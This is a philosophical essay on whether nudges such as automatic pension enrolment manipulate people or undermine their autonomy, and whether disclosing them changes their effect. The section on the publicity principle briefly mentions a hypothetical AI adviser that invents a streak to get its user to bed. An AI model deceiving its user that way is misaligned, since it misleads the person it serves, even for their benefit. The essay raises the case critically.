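Suppose the default leaves Ruth better off. She has no card debt, she could spare the money at thirty, and at sixty-seven she is right to be glad of her pension. Lichtenberg (2016), in *For Your Own Good*, points out that when paternalism succeeds, the complaint against it can't be that it harms people, since it has kept them from harming themselves. Ruth could still object to how her employer got her to save, or to its power to do so.

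### Whose decision was it?

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Bryan Welch made this complaint in a 2010 essay, which Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*. They distinguish freedom, the options a person has, from autonomy, her control over her own evaluation and deliberation. An employer who sets up a voluntary pension gives staff a new option, and those who join do so mainly because it is now available. But if the employer designs the scheme around known weaknesses in how staff decide, it pushes some of them to save instead of persuading them. Their choices then reflect the employer's tactics as well as their own view of the options.

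A post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre contrasts two ways to get a friend to save more. You could work out with her what compound interest would do for her retirement, or you could change the default on her form. She might save the same amount either way, but only the first gives her a reason to save more.

Hausman and Welch think shaping someone's choice can be worse than force. They imagine a government getting people to brush their teeth by flashing a subliminal message during popular television programmes. Those people would brush without having decided to, whereas a driver who puts on a seat belt to avoid a fine has considered the fine and decided to obey, even if she resents the law.

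The best reply is that inertia and framing would have influenced people anyway, as Hausman and Welch accept. So a critic has to show what control people lose when someone uses these influences to help them.

Edna, the professor in Sunstein's example who wants a pension but hasn't got round to joining, seems to lose no control if her university enrols her automatically. Because of inertia, she stays out if she has to sign up and stays in if she is enrolled. She deliberates the same amount either way, but only automatic enrolment gives her what she has decided she wants. If control means that her own judgment settles what happens to her, automatic enrolment gives her more of it.

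Ruth, by contrast, has decided against the pension. If people had to sign up, her inertia would have kept her out, as she wanted. Under the default, the same inertia keeps her enrolled despite her decision. Even if the pension is a good one, this is still a problem, because she gets it only by failing to act on her decision.

Many workers are like neither of them, because they have no settled view. Hausman wrote in 2022 that people often construct their preferences about pensions on the fly, so a default may help them form a preference without overriding one. He now defends default enrolment using prudential rules of thumb that hold for most people but not everyone. If a worker had no view before being enrolled, it is hard to say that the employer has displaced the worker's will.

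Hausman and Welch answered this in 2010, writing that deliberate shaping "still imposes the will of one agent on another" even where people would have chosen just as badly by themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) supports them with the example of a man riding a packed subway car to a job interview. Passengers are bound to bump into each other, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door.

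But the rival misses his interview. To test the objection without that harm, suppose the man sees a stranger about to miss her stop and bumps her onto the platform just in time. Some people would thank him. Others would ask why he hadn't just told her, and they would have a better case if he had had several minutes to do so. An employer has years to tell its employees what would benefit them.

Telling people things influences them too. Lichtenberg recounts a case from the lawyer William Simon, who early in his career defended a housekeeper, Mrs Jones, accused of leaving the scene of a minor traffic accident. She had to choose between a trial and a plea deal that would give her a criminal record, which she could apply to have sealed after a year. Simon insisted that the decision was hers, set out the pros and cons of the deal, and ended by saying that it probably wouldn't do her any practical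 harm, "but it wouldn't be total justice". She was ready to refuse, but took the deal after a more experienced colleague went over the same considerations with her. He left the disadvantages of a trial until last, said slightly more about the remote chance of jail, and didn't mention total justice.

Lichtenberg concludes that in practice informing can almost never be separated from nudging. Hausman and Welch had already accepted that an argument may succeed because of the speaker's smile or air of authority, but they see a huge difference in aim between offering someone facts and taking advantage of her inattention. That seems right about the two extremes, though it doesn't settle how to classify Simon's colleague, who may have been doing some of each. Ruth's employer sends her a letter, but it is closer to the second extreme, because it wouldn't need her inertia if the letter persuaded her.

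Explaining the method to Ruth might not restore her control. *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings* separates the worry that people don't know about a nudge from the worry that it works through things they don't consider meaningful to the decision. Ruth could know exactly why the default keeps her in the scheme and still not think a tiresome form is a reason to save.

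### Manipulating someone into a good decision

Sunstein defines manipulation as influence that does not sufficiently engage a person's reflection, but this definition does not settle Ruth's case. Two other accounts give more definite tests.

The political theorist Martin Wilkinson argues on a London School of Economics blog that people can be manipulated in their own interests, and even into doing what they would have done anyway. He thinks manipulation is wrong because of how it works. In a 2013 paper he tied manipulation to intentionally perverting the way someone chooses, which is close to the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". In Wilkinson's view, a manipulator must therefore intend to control someone and use an underhand method to do it.

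Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. On this view, a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of one of these standards. Noggle has since developed the idea into the Mistake Account (Noggle 2026, *The Mistake Account of Manipulation*). According to the publisher's summary of Noggle's 2025 book, manipulation is presumptively immoral because it gets someone to make a mistake, and the worst cases also damage the person's well-being and autonomy.

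On Wilkinson's test, whether a pension default manipulates people depends on what the employer intends. If the employer accepts that some staff have good reasons not to save, and wants those people to opt out, it isn't trying to control anyone. If it wants everyone enrolled and would make saving compulsory if the default failed, it does intend to control them, and it is manipulating them if its method is also underhand. So two employers could send Ruth identical letters and only one of them might be manipulating her. She can't see their intentions, but she could learn something from how each one reacts when many people opt out.

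The default does fairly well on Noggle's test. Ruth's beliefs about the scheme are true, and it doesn't provoke any unsuitable emotion. She was slow with forms before she took the job, so her employer is using a fault she already had. A critic could instead cite Massimo Renzo, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses. Renzo thinks that a manipulator may get someone to do what she has good reason to do, but for the wrong reason. Ruth has good reason to save, but she saves because leaving the scheme is a nuisance. On this view, an employer who counts on that may be manipulating her even though she ends up with the right result.

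A vivid but true warning is easier to defend. A health department that shows smokers a former smoker's missing jaw clearly wants them to quit, so the result of Wilkinson's test depends on the method. The method looks fine on Noggle's test, because smoking is dangerous enough to warrant fear and the picture directs attention to something that matters. The picture may even correct a fault in someone who knows the risks but never thinks about them. But it would introduce a fault if it left people much more afraid of a rare consequence than of a common one.

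An exaggerated warning fails both tests. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron writes in The New York Review of Books that 15 to 20 per cent of sixty-year-old men who have smoked a pack a day for forty years will die of lung cancer. Suppose a health department knew this but put 60 per cent on a poster. A man who quit because of the poster might gain years of life, but the department would have manipulated him by giving him a false belief.

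If the officials sincerely believed the 60 per cent figure, the smoker would still be misinformed, but philosophers would disagree about whether they had manipulated him. Noggle's 1996 account depends on what the influencer regards as a fault, so the officials would be mistaken but not manipulative. Others, such as Jason Hanna, go by whether the belief is in fact faulty, so they would count this as manipulation.

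A true statement can also mislead. Waldron discusses the statement that alcohol is responsible for 31 per cent of American traffic deaths. People can't judge from this how dangerous drunk driving is unless they also know how much driving is done drunk. If 31 per cent of all driving were drunk, a drunk trip would be no more deadly than a sober one, but if only 1 per cent were, it would be about 44 times as deadly. Officials quote this statistic rather than a less frightening one that Waldron sets beside it, which is also accurate. Americans reported about 112 million episodes of drunk driving a year, and crashes involving drunk drivers killed 10,228 people in 2010, or roughly one person for every 11,000 episodes.

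### Nudges that give reasons

Some nudges seem to make people think better. Levy (2017) calls these "nudges to reason" in *Nudges in a post-truth world*. He cites a study of myths about President Obama's policies, in which a correction from a liberal think tank on a liberal news channel made conservatives' attitudes to Obama more negative, but one from conservative sources worked. Choosing a conservative messenger is a nudge, because the facts are the same whoever reports them. But people can't check most things for themselves, so it makes sense to give more weight to sources that seem reliable and well disposed towards them. Levy concludes that a well-chosen messenger appeals to an ability that is part of reasoning, rather than bypassing reasoning.

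Geoff Keeling objected that these nudges don't respect autonomy. Levy (2017), in *Nudges to reason*, replied that Keeling had shown at most that they may threaten autonomy in certain uses and circumstances. A trusted messenger can also spread a falsehood, as an argument can.

Levy later extended the defence to nudging in general. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), he rejects a premise he thinks both sides share, that nudges bypass reasoning. He explains in The Philosophers' Magazine that the fast, automatic parts of the mind also reason, since they respond to information in ways that usually fit it. Someone who jumps back from a stick that might be a snake is reacting sensibly. People keep defaults partly because they take them as recommendations, and a recommendation from someone better informed is a reason to follow it. Slow reflection also makes mistakes. People tend to accept the invalid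 argument that all elephants have big ears, Dumbo has big ears, and so Dumbo is an elephant, because the conclusion is true. Levy concludes that nudging, like arguing, is disrespectful when it gives people misleading information.

Like Sunstein's defence, this works best for workers who take the default as advice. It doesn't help much with Ruth, who understood the recommendation, disagreed with it, and stays only because leaving takes effort.

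Another worry applies even if Levy is right about how the mind works. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that nudging can manipulate people even when it is compatible with reasoning, because designers can rely on people to guide themselves towards the designers' ends. For example, whoever sets a default can easily steer a worker who sensibly takes it as advice.

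### Being managed for your own good

Waldron's main objection concerns dignity, meaning a person's sense of her own worth as a chooser. He notices that Sunstein's writing separates ordinary people, with their laziness and rules of thumb, from a "we" who understand those failings and arrange choices around them. This reminds him of what the philosopher Bernard Williams called Government House utilitarianism, in which colonial governors know the moral truth but give simple rules to the natives, whom they don't trust with anything more complicated.

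Waldron accepts that a well-meaning nudger is serving Waldron's own ends, and may be right about what is best for him. He still objects that the nudger is using his choosing as a mere means to those ends, whereas people usually complain of being used for someone else's. A nudge that relies on his inertia doesn't help him overcome it, which he compares to indulging a child.

Sunstein responds by asking what is demeaning about automatic enrolment when people have an unconstrained right to opt out. He also suggests that people who appeal to autonomy are often making a quick, intuitive judgment about welfare. Waldron finds this tone-deaf, since for him autonomy concerns how people pursue what they want and isn't just another thing they want. In *Waldron, Sunstein, and nudge paternalism*, published on In Due Course, the philosopher Joseph Heath thought a later reply from Sunstein was "too tepid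 by far" and that Waldron's view was exactly the one to get away from.

Sunstein's question is hard for Waldron to answer in the case of a single pension default. The default applies to the finance director as well as to Ruth, so it doesn't single anyone out as a poor chooser. An employer can also justify it without insulting anyone, for example by saying that most staff want a pension and the default saves them the paperwork. The insult is clearer if the employer's reason is that staff are too lazy to be trusted with the decision, and this could be the real reason even if the letter gives the polite one.

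Waldron grants that Sunstein's proposals look sensible one at a time, and that his own objections can sound hysterical. He is more bothered by a "nudge-world" in which officials arrange almost every choice and companies arrange the rest. A person might reasonably accept help with her pension without wanting the same help with her lunch, her reading and her friendships.

### A kind employer with too much power

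Waldron also asks why people should trust the nudgers, since governments sometimes set out to mislead. Some philosophers would object even to perfectly trustworthy nudgers. In the republican tradition, whose leading modern defender is Philip Pettit, freedom means not living under a power you can't control. *The Power to Nudge* (Schmidt 2017) says that one party has "alien control" over a person when it can influence her life in ways she doesn't control. She is less free even if the party never uses this power. So a kind employer and a harsh one can dominate Ruth equally, although she would much rather work for the kind one.

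Interference by itself isn't domination on this view. Schmidt borrows an example from Pettit about someone who wants to eat less sugar and gives the key to the candy cabinet to a partner, who must return it at 24 hours' notice if asked. The partner keeps the cabinet locked, but only on the terms the owner set. Someone can also be in control without constantly acting. A rider who leaves the reins loose while the horse goes the right way is still in control, because she would pull on them if it went the wrong way.

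Schmidt argues that citizens can have this sort of control over a government that nudges them, provided the nudges are transparent enough and democratic institutions keep them in check. People must be able to go on contesting a nudge after it is in place, even if they once consented to it. He notes that car safety rules, drug approvals and European farm subsidies already shape what people can buy in ways that few shoppers could explain, and that nudges are often easier to understand. He adds that companies nudge people without any democratic control, so more public nudging can reduce the uncontrolled power in people's lives.

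This answers the objection better for some defaults than for others. British law requires Ruth's employer to enrol her, so she and other voters can press for a different law. The American company that Madrian and Shea studied chose its own default, and its staff had no vote on it. Schmidt's reply would work there only if there were some other check on the employer, such as a union or regulator.

Even in Britain, voters hold democratic control collectively. If most of them like automatic enrolment, Ruth will be outvoted, as she might be on any law. The only control she has by herself is the opt-out form, and her inertia weakens that control.

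### Losing practice at choosing

The philosopher Luc Bovens worried in 2009 that nudging could, over time, leave people with what he calls a fragmented self. Someone may act well where she is nudged and badly elsewhere, so that her actions no longer fit together with her own preferences. Ruth, for example, might save steadily at work and spend freely everywhere else without deciding how much her future matters to her. Bovens also fears that people who get less practice at choosing will become worse at it.

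Mark White, who wrote *The Manipulation of Choice*, makes a similar argument in *Policy Options*. He writes that parents let children make mistakes so that they will learn, while nudges hide the consequences of people's bad choices from them. Officials then keep seeing people choose badly and keep intervening.

White cites no study showing that nudged people choose worse elsewhere, but Choukhmane's finding about British workers who changed jobs is consistent with the worry. Workers whose old employer had enrolled them in a pension were less likely to join a new one on their own. They may have got out of the habit of deciding, or felt less need to join because they already had some savings.

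Pensions are also a poor subject for learning from mistakes, because a worker who saves too little finds out at about sixty-seven and can't try again. A sign-up rule wouldn't have taught Ruth anything either, since she would have stayed out without having to think. White's argument is stronger for choices that people make often and whose results they soon see, such as what to eat for lunch.

In *On the ethics of public nudging*, Schubert (2015) says that nudges hardly threaten autonomy but may threaten what he calls agency, a person's lifelong work of making herself who she is. He calls the danger "excessive convenience". But he denies that anyone does this work unaided. People have limited attention and willpower, so they rely on their surroundings, which they sometimes arrange deliberately, for example by moving the cake to the back of the fridge. He therefore suggests asking whether we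 could see a nudge as something the person has voluntarily outsourced. The savers who signed up for Save More Tomorrow did outsource a decision, and Edna would probably be happy to do the same, though Ruth wouldn't.

### Teaching people to choose

Waldron ends his review by wishing that somebody would make him a better chooser. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff call policies meant to do this "boosts", and they contrast them with nudges in a 2017 paper. A nudge is meant to lead people to a particular choice, while a boost is meant to build a competence that they can then use as they like.

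A standard example is teaching people to turn percentages into counts. Suppose 1 per cent of people have a disease, and a test detects it in 90 per cent of those who have it but gives a false alarm in 9 per cent of those who don't. Among 1,000 people, ten have the disease, and nine of those test positive. Of the other 990, about 89 also test positive. So only 9 of the 98 people with a positive result are ill, or about 9 per cent, though many people would guess that someone who tests positive is very likely ill. Someone who learns this method can use it on the next test result too, including when a doctor or advertiser wants to frighten her.

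Boosting avoids most of the complaints against nudging. It works only if people take part, it doesn't depend on their staying biased, and it leaves the decision to them. But whoever designs the lesson still has some influence. Lichtenberg describes an experiment in which people in remote Ethiopian villages watched documentaries about others nearby who had worked their way out of poverty. Six months later, the researchers found small positive effects on saving and on the number of children in school. The stories were true, but the researchers could have shown equally true stories about people who tried and failed.

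The main difficulty is that a lesson may not change what people do. Waldron quotes Thaler and Sunstein's observation that employees leave retirement seminars excited about saving more and then don't follow through. Ruth understands compound interest but doesn't get round to things. Getting round to things is harder to teach, and if she did learn it, she would leave the pension scheme.

Teaching also takes time. Suppose a firm gives 1,000 employees a two-hour course, and 30 of them avoid a pension mistake as a result. The course takes 2,000 hours of staff time, or about 67 hours for each mistake avoided, while a default takes almost none. The course would compare better if it also helped those people choose mortgages and loans later, but they may have forgotten it by then. Boosting is therefore most attractive for decisions that come up repeatedly. It is less useful for one-off decisions,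 when there is no time to teach, or when people already know what they ought to do.

### What a bigger pension would answer

Imagine that Ruth's pension were twice as large, and consider which of these complaints would become weaker.

The complaint about learning is that Ruth loses practice at choosing. This is bad for her mainly because she may choose worse later, and a large enough pension could make up for that.

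Wilkinson thinks benefit can also outweigh manipulation. His example is dashed lines on a road that make drivers feel they are going faster, so that they slow down and crash less. If this is manipulation, he says, it is a tiny amount and worth it. But he thinks manipulating people without their consent is probably unethical unless the benefit is major. Benefit also seems able to outweigh the complaint about control. Hausman and Welch support some paternalistic laws that limit people's freedom, such as seat-belt requirements, so they don't treat a person's say over her own life as absolute. In Levy's account of the debate, too, bypassing someone's deliberation is a wrong that other considerations can outweigh. Ruth could accept that her employer was justified overall and still fairly question why it hadn't just asked her.

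A bigger pension does not reduce domination, because a generous employer can still have unchecked power over its staff. Staff need a way to check that power. If they have one, the domination objection fails even if the pension is small.

The pension doesn't answer Waldron's complaint either, because he has already granted that the nudger may be right about what is good for him. Anyone who rejects his complaint has to argue, as Sunstein does, that a default with an easy way out isn't an insult, rather than that the pension makes up for one.

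A person's agreement can answer objections to a nudge that the benefit to them can't. Wilkinson holds that if people agree to a nudge, it doesn't violate their autonomy even if it manipulates them. He says he would have been glad of an opt-out pension, since he took eight years to join a pension scheme. Ruth didn't agree to the nudge at thirty, and being glad of it at sixty-seven doesn't count as agreement.

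*When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* reports that most scholars now accept nudging under certain conditions, and that the debate has moved towards three of them: that a nudge is easy to resist, transparent and rational. None of the three requires that the person gains. Ruth's default is easy to resist in principle, though less easy for her, and it isn't very rational if it works by tiring her out. Its transparency depends on what her employer has told her.

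## Does the influence have to be hidden?

Ruth's employer could add a line to its letter: "Some people who mean to leave the scheme never get round to it, which is one reason so many stay." If she would stay anyway, the employer gains nothing by leaving the line out, so it needs another reason to omit it, such as keeping the letter short. If the line would get her to fill in the form, the employer is relying on her not knowing this as well as on her inertia. It then has to justify withholding the information as well as keeping her in the scheme.

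Bovens (2008) gave the best-known statement of this worry in *The Ethics of Nudge*, where he wrote that nudges "work best in the dark". He gives the example of car buyers who often add an expensive radio, though they would never pay that much for it a day later. When somebody points this out, they try to be more consistent, either by refusing the radio or by telling themselves that it would still be worth buying the next day. Bovens infers that they had been following a rule they couldn't endorse. He thinks the same may happen with students who learn that their cafeteria has put the healthy food first to improve their diet.

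### Knowing the method and spotting the instance

Bovens imagines a government that splices pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme, each too brief for viewers to notice. If the government announced that it uses such pictures, it would provide type transparency, which means disclosing that a kind of influence is in use. Viewers would still lack token transparency, the ability to spot each instance of it. If they accepted the policy, they couldn't check how the government used it, and the government could slip in advertisements for itself before the next election without their noticing.

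In a cafeteria, by contrast, anyone can see where the fruit is. The staff could also put up a sign explaining the arrangement, but Bovens fears that this would weaken the effect. So he asks only that a watchful person could work out what the nudge is for and expose it if it goes too far. According to *Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015), a 2011 House of Lords report similarly said that telling people directly would be ethically better, but that it was enough if a perceptive person could detect the nudge, partly because fuller openness might make nudges less effective.

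This requirement can protect people who aren't watchful, as long as somebody else is. One alert customer can complain about the cafeteria on behalf of everyone who eats there. The requirement protects people much less when the influence happens in private and differs from person to person, because then only the person being influenced can notice it and complain.

### Could you defend it openly?

Thaler and Sunstein use a different test, the publicity principle, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls. It forbids a government to choose a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend openly to its citizens. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, set out the two reasons Thaler and Sunstein give for it. The practical reason is that a government that breaks the rule risks embarrassment when the truth comes out. The other is that a government that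 couldn't defend its policy to its citizens fails to respect them and treats them as tools, much as a liar does.

Automatic enrolment easily meets the principle, because ministers can defend it in public. But the principle requires only that someone could defend a policy, not that they have told anyone about it. Hansen and Jespersen object that this is compatible with plain paternalism. An official who is sure of his cause may be happy to defend a nudge if asked but say nothing until then. Similarly, the developer of the AI adviser that invents a streak to get its user to bed might be willing to defend invented streaks as a general policy, but the adviser couldn't tell the user that his streak is invented without spoiling the effect.

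Thaler and Sunstein see that the principle isn't enough. They reject subliminal advertising even if the government announces it because, they argue, nobody can monitor what they can't see. Hansen and Jespersen reply that this stricter standard would also condemn nudges that Thaler and Sunstein like, such as the lines on Lake Shore Drive in Chicago that trick drivers into slowing down.

They propose instead to sort nudges by whether the person could reasonably be expected to work out the aim and method from the nudge itself, and by whether the nudge engages reflection or works automatically.

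| | Engages reflection | Works automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | "Look right" painted on London streets; making driving-licence applicants say whether they will donate organs | Relaxing music while passengers board a plane; a printer set to print on both sides |
| Not transparent | Describing the risks of treatments so as to favour one of them | Smaller plates in a cafeteria; making people organ donors unless they opt out |

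Hansen and Jespersen worry least about transparent nudges that engage reflection, and they count Save More Tomorrow among them. They think Bovens exaggerated the need for secrecy, because some nudges work only if people notice them. The words "look right" at a crossing, for example, can't help a pedestrian who doesn't see them. Openness also lets people resist a nudge if they dislike its aim.

The table puts two defaults in different rows. Someone who prints a letter sees at once that it is double-sided, but an organ donor who never signed anything may not know there was a default. Ruth's pension default is more like the printer's, because she has a letter and a deduction on every payslip. She can easily see the aim. The method is less obvious, though she may work it out after leaving the form unreturned for a few months. In *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics*, Hansen adds that people should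 also be able to tell who is behind a nudge, and Ruth can. Loss framing, which belongs with the slanted description of risks, is usually much harder to see through.

### What happens when people know

Researchers could test Bovens's prediction. Loewenstein and colleagues asked about 760 Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a form that records which treatments a person wants if they become too ill to say. For five treatments, including dialysis and a feeding tube, the form already had an answer ticked. On half the forms the ticked answers were for comfort, and on the other half they were for prolonging life. The researchers chose at random which form each person got and whether to explain the defaults before or after the person filled it in. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked.

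Among people who didn't yet know about the defaults, 46.9 per cent of answers favoured comfort when comfort was the default, compared with 30.2 per cent when the default was prolonging life. With a warning, the figures were 50.7 and 41.2 per cent. The default still had an effect, but the gap shrank from about 17 points to about 10. The researchers say the warning may have weakened the default. Others have since cited the study as evidence that disclosure makes no difference, a stronger claim than those figures support.

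Telling people afterwards didn't undo the influence either. On the blank form, people who had just learned about the defaults still showed a gap of 11 points. The defaults didn't affect answers to a more general question about whether to put comfort or a longer life first. Around 80 per cent chose comfort whichever form they had, probably because they already had a firm view.

*Ethically Deployed Defaults* (Steffel, Williams and Pogacar, 2016) reports seven experiments. In one, the researchers gave free hot chocolate to 209 people at an American university. When a sign said it came with whipped cream unless they asked otherwise, everyone took the cream, but when the default was no cream, only 6 per cent did. With a second sign explaining what the default was meant to do, the figures were 90 and 2 per cent. In another experiment, 429 online workers could do extra surveys for two cents each.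 They did 9.6 surveys on average if they had to remove the ones they didn't want, and 7.0 if they had to add the ones they wanted. Disclosure didn't reliably change the difference.

In an experiment, 817 people chose energy-saving upgrades for an imaginary flat, and the landlord explained his default either before or after they chose. Those told beforehand thought him more ethical (5.0 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale) and were more willing to deal with him again. This gives a well-meaning landlord a good reason to be open, since he seems to lose little influence and gains some trust.

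In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, by Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues, participants received €10 and could give some of it to a fund that buys up carbon permits. A button suggested a default of €8. Some people saw only the button, while others also read that the default might influence them, that its purpose was to encourage higher contributions, or both. In a 2016 version with 214 Dutch students, the default raised donations among people told its purpose, with or without the message about its influence, but the result was unclear for those told only about its influence. In the version published in 2018, with 498 people, none of the messages significantly changed the default's effect. The experiment tested a nudge that costs people money for the sake of the climate, so it gives little evidence of how they react to one meant for their own good.

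*Fear of the Light*, by Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, combined 114 results from 21 publications with 20,988 participants. On average, disclosure increased the effect of a nudge by 0.04 standard deviations, which is close to nothing. But the results differed widely between studies, so disclosure may strengthen some nudges and weaken others. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) describes examples of both. In an experiment by Gråd and colleagues, the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62 to 50 per cent when they knew about the default. But Paunov and colleagues repeatedly found that at least one of their messages made people more likely to keep the default.

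Some of that increase may have little to do with openness. One message in these studies told participants that going along would guarantee that the researchers could meet their objectives, which is closer to a plea than a disclosure. When Paunov and colleagues tested one of their earlier messages by itself, it seemed to change behaviour at least as much as the default did. Also, many participants were online workers who need researchers' approval to get paid.

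### Going along without agreeing

Some researchers would use these results to decide which nudges are acceptable. Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz (2021), in *To follow or not to follow the herd?*, argue that people who keep following a nudge once they know how it works are signalling that they don't object. If a nudge stops working once people know about it, they argue, the government can only use it effectively by hiding it, which would be illegitimate. In their experiment, disclosure weakened the effect of a message that used other people's choices to steer participants towards a riskier lottery.

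Failing this test seems to count against a nudge, since it suggests that some people wouldn't have gone along knowingly. Passing it is less informative. Steffel and colleagues think defaults still work after disclosure because people don't know how to counteract them, much as a visual illusion persists after someone explains it. They predicted, and found, that a default has less effect when people have to say why they prefer it or its alternative, whereas disclosure alone hadn't reduced the effect.

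Defaults also kept working when people were told about them, whichever option was the default. Almost everyone took cream with their hot chocolate when it was included, and almost everyone went without when it wasn't. The drinkers can't all have wanted cream in one case and not in the other, so most were probably indifferent. That is fine for hot chocolate but more worrying for a feeding tube. Ruth's default would pass the test even though she objects to it.

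Another problem is that many people in these experiments didn't take in the disclosure. Michaelsen reports that in several studies no more than about half of participants could answer simple questions about it. In two studies by van Rookhuijzen and colleagues, about a third of people noticed that an option had been preselected, and only about 60 per cent did when a message pointed it out.

This could hide a large effect. Suppose a default changes the choices of 30 per cent of the people who don't notice it and none of those who do. If a third of people notice it unaided, the default changes 20 per cent of all choices. If a message raises the share who notice to 60 per cent, the default changes 12 per cent. Researchers studying a few hundred people could easily miss that drop of 8 points and conclude that telling people about the default makes no difference, even though the default has no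 effect on those who notice it.

Disclosure may also be most useful to the people a default suits least. Chew (2023) found that people who learned of a default that went against their preference became more interested in finding out how to record their wishes for future medical care, apparently because they resented the pressure. If Ruth reacted the same way, the extra line in the letter might finally get her to fill in the form, while colleagues who were happy with the default ignored it.

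### Beyond defaults

Of the 114 results that Bruns, Fillon and colleagues collected, 103 concern defaults. Only two come from field trials with a real nudge, and most of the choices involved little or no money. Researchers have tried disclosing a few other nudges, including messages about what other people do and the placement of healthy food in shops, and mostly found that disclosure didn't weaken them. *Should I tell you or should I not* reports the same for a nudge that gave Germans information about organ donation. Loss framing isn't among the nudges Michaelsen reviews.

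Disclosure probably weakens some influences more than others. If a default works because opting out takes effort, it takes just as much effort for people who know this. A false deadline, however, doesn't work on a customer who knows the salesman made it up. The effect on loss framing is less clear. Someone who learns that a leaflet mentions only what smokers lose could restate each loss as a gain from quitting and perhaps feel less alarmed. But Steffel and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can't overcome a frame just by thinking about it, so the alarm might remain.

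Conversation is harder still to make transparent. Suppose a pension adviser spends an hour with Ruth. He decides which fact to leave until last, when to sound worried and which of his other clients to mention. He could say at the start that he tends to stress what people stand to lose, but that would only be type transparency. He would have to keep interrupting himself to point out each instance. He can also change tactics if she sees through one of them, which a printed form can't do. So an experiment in which people read one sentence about one default is weak evidence about what would happen if he were open with her.

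### Asking for it in advance

People can know about an influence without noticing it at the moment it works. Bovens sees little to object to when people nudge themselves, or choose a partner partly because he will nudge them. He notes that such tricks work best on people who can half forget about them. A woman who asks her husband to reorganise the kitchen has agreed to the method, even if she doesn't notice where he has put the biscuits.

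People can also use their dislike of losing money, as the smokers who paid a deposit did. In a commitment contract, someone agrees to forfeit a sum if they miss a goal, and usually names a referee to decide whether they met it. A person can also give an adviser instructions in advance. Suppose Edna knows she panics when share prices fall. She tells her financial adviser that if she ever asks him to sell in a crash, he should first dwell on how much she would have lost by selling in earlier ones.

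Edna's instruction counts as consent to what her adviser later does only if it is fairly specific. It should state the aim, in this case keeping her invested until she retires. If she had asked him to do "whatever is good for me", he could justify almost anything. It should also say which methods he may use. Edna has agreed to hear about losses at a moment when they will frighten her, but she hasn't agreed to invented figures or daily phone calls. And it should name who may use these methods, because she may trust her adviser but not the firm's sales department.

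The instruction also needs a way to end. In a crash, Edna may well tell the adviser to forget it and sell. The instruction was useless if he obeys at once, but if he never obeys, he has taken control of her money. She could settle this beforehand by choosing a notice period, as in Pettit's example of the candy cabinet. Two days, for example, would give a panic time to pass, and after that he would have to sell even if he still thought she was wrong.

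Some consent should lapse when circumstances change, even if no one withdraws it. Suppose a man gives a friend £200, to be returned if he goes to the gym 24 times in eight weeks, and he breaks his ankle in the third week. Under the terms he loses the money. But he agreed to them to get fit, and the threat of losing it can no longer help him do that. The friend should ask for his consent again, or they could have agreed at the start that a doctor's note would cancel the deal. An exception for "good reasons" would be too loose, because he could count a rainy evening as one.

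Consent also weakens over time. If Edna's instruction renews every year unless she cancels it, it relies on her inertia. After ten years of silence, her adviser can't tell whether she still agrees or has forgotten. He should ask her now and then, and make it as easy to say no as yes.

### Can other people's approval stand in for consent?

A government can't collect an instruction like Edna's from every citizen, but it can find out what people think of nudges in general. Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues note that Reisch and Sunstein (2016) found general support for nudges in six European countries. Support is lower for influences that people are less conscious of. Felsen and colleagues (2013) asked people to judge descriptions of nudges, and many had reservations about those they saw as covert. Jung and Mellers (2016) found that Americans supported telling employees about the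 benefits of a basic medical plan more than enrolling them in it by default.

Michaelsen points out that such comparisons can't show that openness is what people care about, because informing employees and enrolling them differ in other ways, most obviously in who has to act. A better survey would describe the same default with and without a notice. In experiments where people faced a default themselves, being told about it beforehand mostly made no difference to how free or satisfied they felt. Some studies found that people thought worse of whoever set the default if they learned about it only afterwards.

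A respondent who approves of a nudge may also be thinking of its effect on other people. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues mention the "third person effect", people's tendency not to worry much that they themselves could be manipulated. Someone might support a pension default because she thinks other people manage money badly, but be annoyed to find that it had kept her in a scheme she meant to leave.

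Even sincere approval counts as consent only for the person who gives it. Suppose 80 of a firm's 100 workers approve of the default and 20 want to opt out, but 8 of those 20 never get round to it. The 80 can't consent on behalf of the 8, any more than Edna's colleagues could give her adviser permission to frighten her. Majority approval still matters, because fewer people will be stuck in a default that most of them want than in one they dislike, and it may be a good reason to pass a law.

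Bovens raises the same problem about a majority that elects a government on a promise to nudge. He would require that any watchful person be able to recognize each nudge, which protects the minority who never wanted to be nudged. This helps people who would resist a nudge if they noticed it, but it doesn't help Ruth, who noticed long ago.

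## Should AI advisers steer people around their biases?

Suppose Edna wants a pension and Ruth doesn't. A pension default treats them alike, but an AI adviser could ask each of them what she wants, or look at her bank account, and then treat them differently. Sunstein hopes such advisers can solve the problem of nudges that help some people and harm others.

In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) calls AI advisers "choice engines", which recommend one or more options based on information about a person and what they want. Someone buying a laptop might ask for one that costs under $1,200, weighs less than three pounds and runs for eight hours. Any shopping filter can do that, but Sunstein also wants choice engines to correct for missing information and biases. He is especially concerned with "internalities", the costs that people impose on their future selves.

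### Buying a car

Suppose Edna is choosing between two cars that differ only in price and fuel. The petrol car does 25 miles per gallon. The hybrid does 50 but costs $3,000 more. An engine could help her as follows:

1. It asks how far she drives. She says 10,000 miles a year.
2. It works out the running costs. The petrol car uses 400 gallons a year and the hybrid 200, so at $3 a gallon the hybrid saves her $600 a year.
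3. It converts the savings into today's money. With a discount rate of 4 per cent, $600 a year for ten years is worth about $4,870 now.
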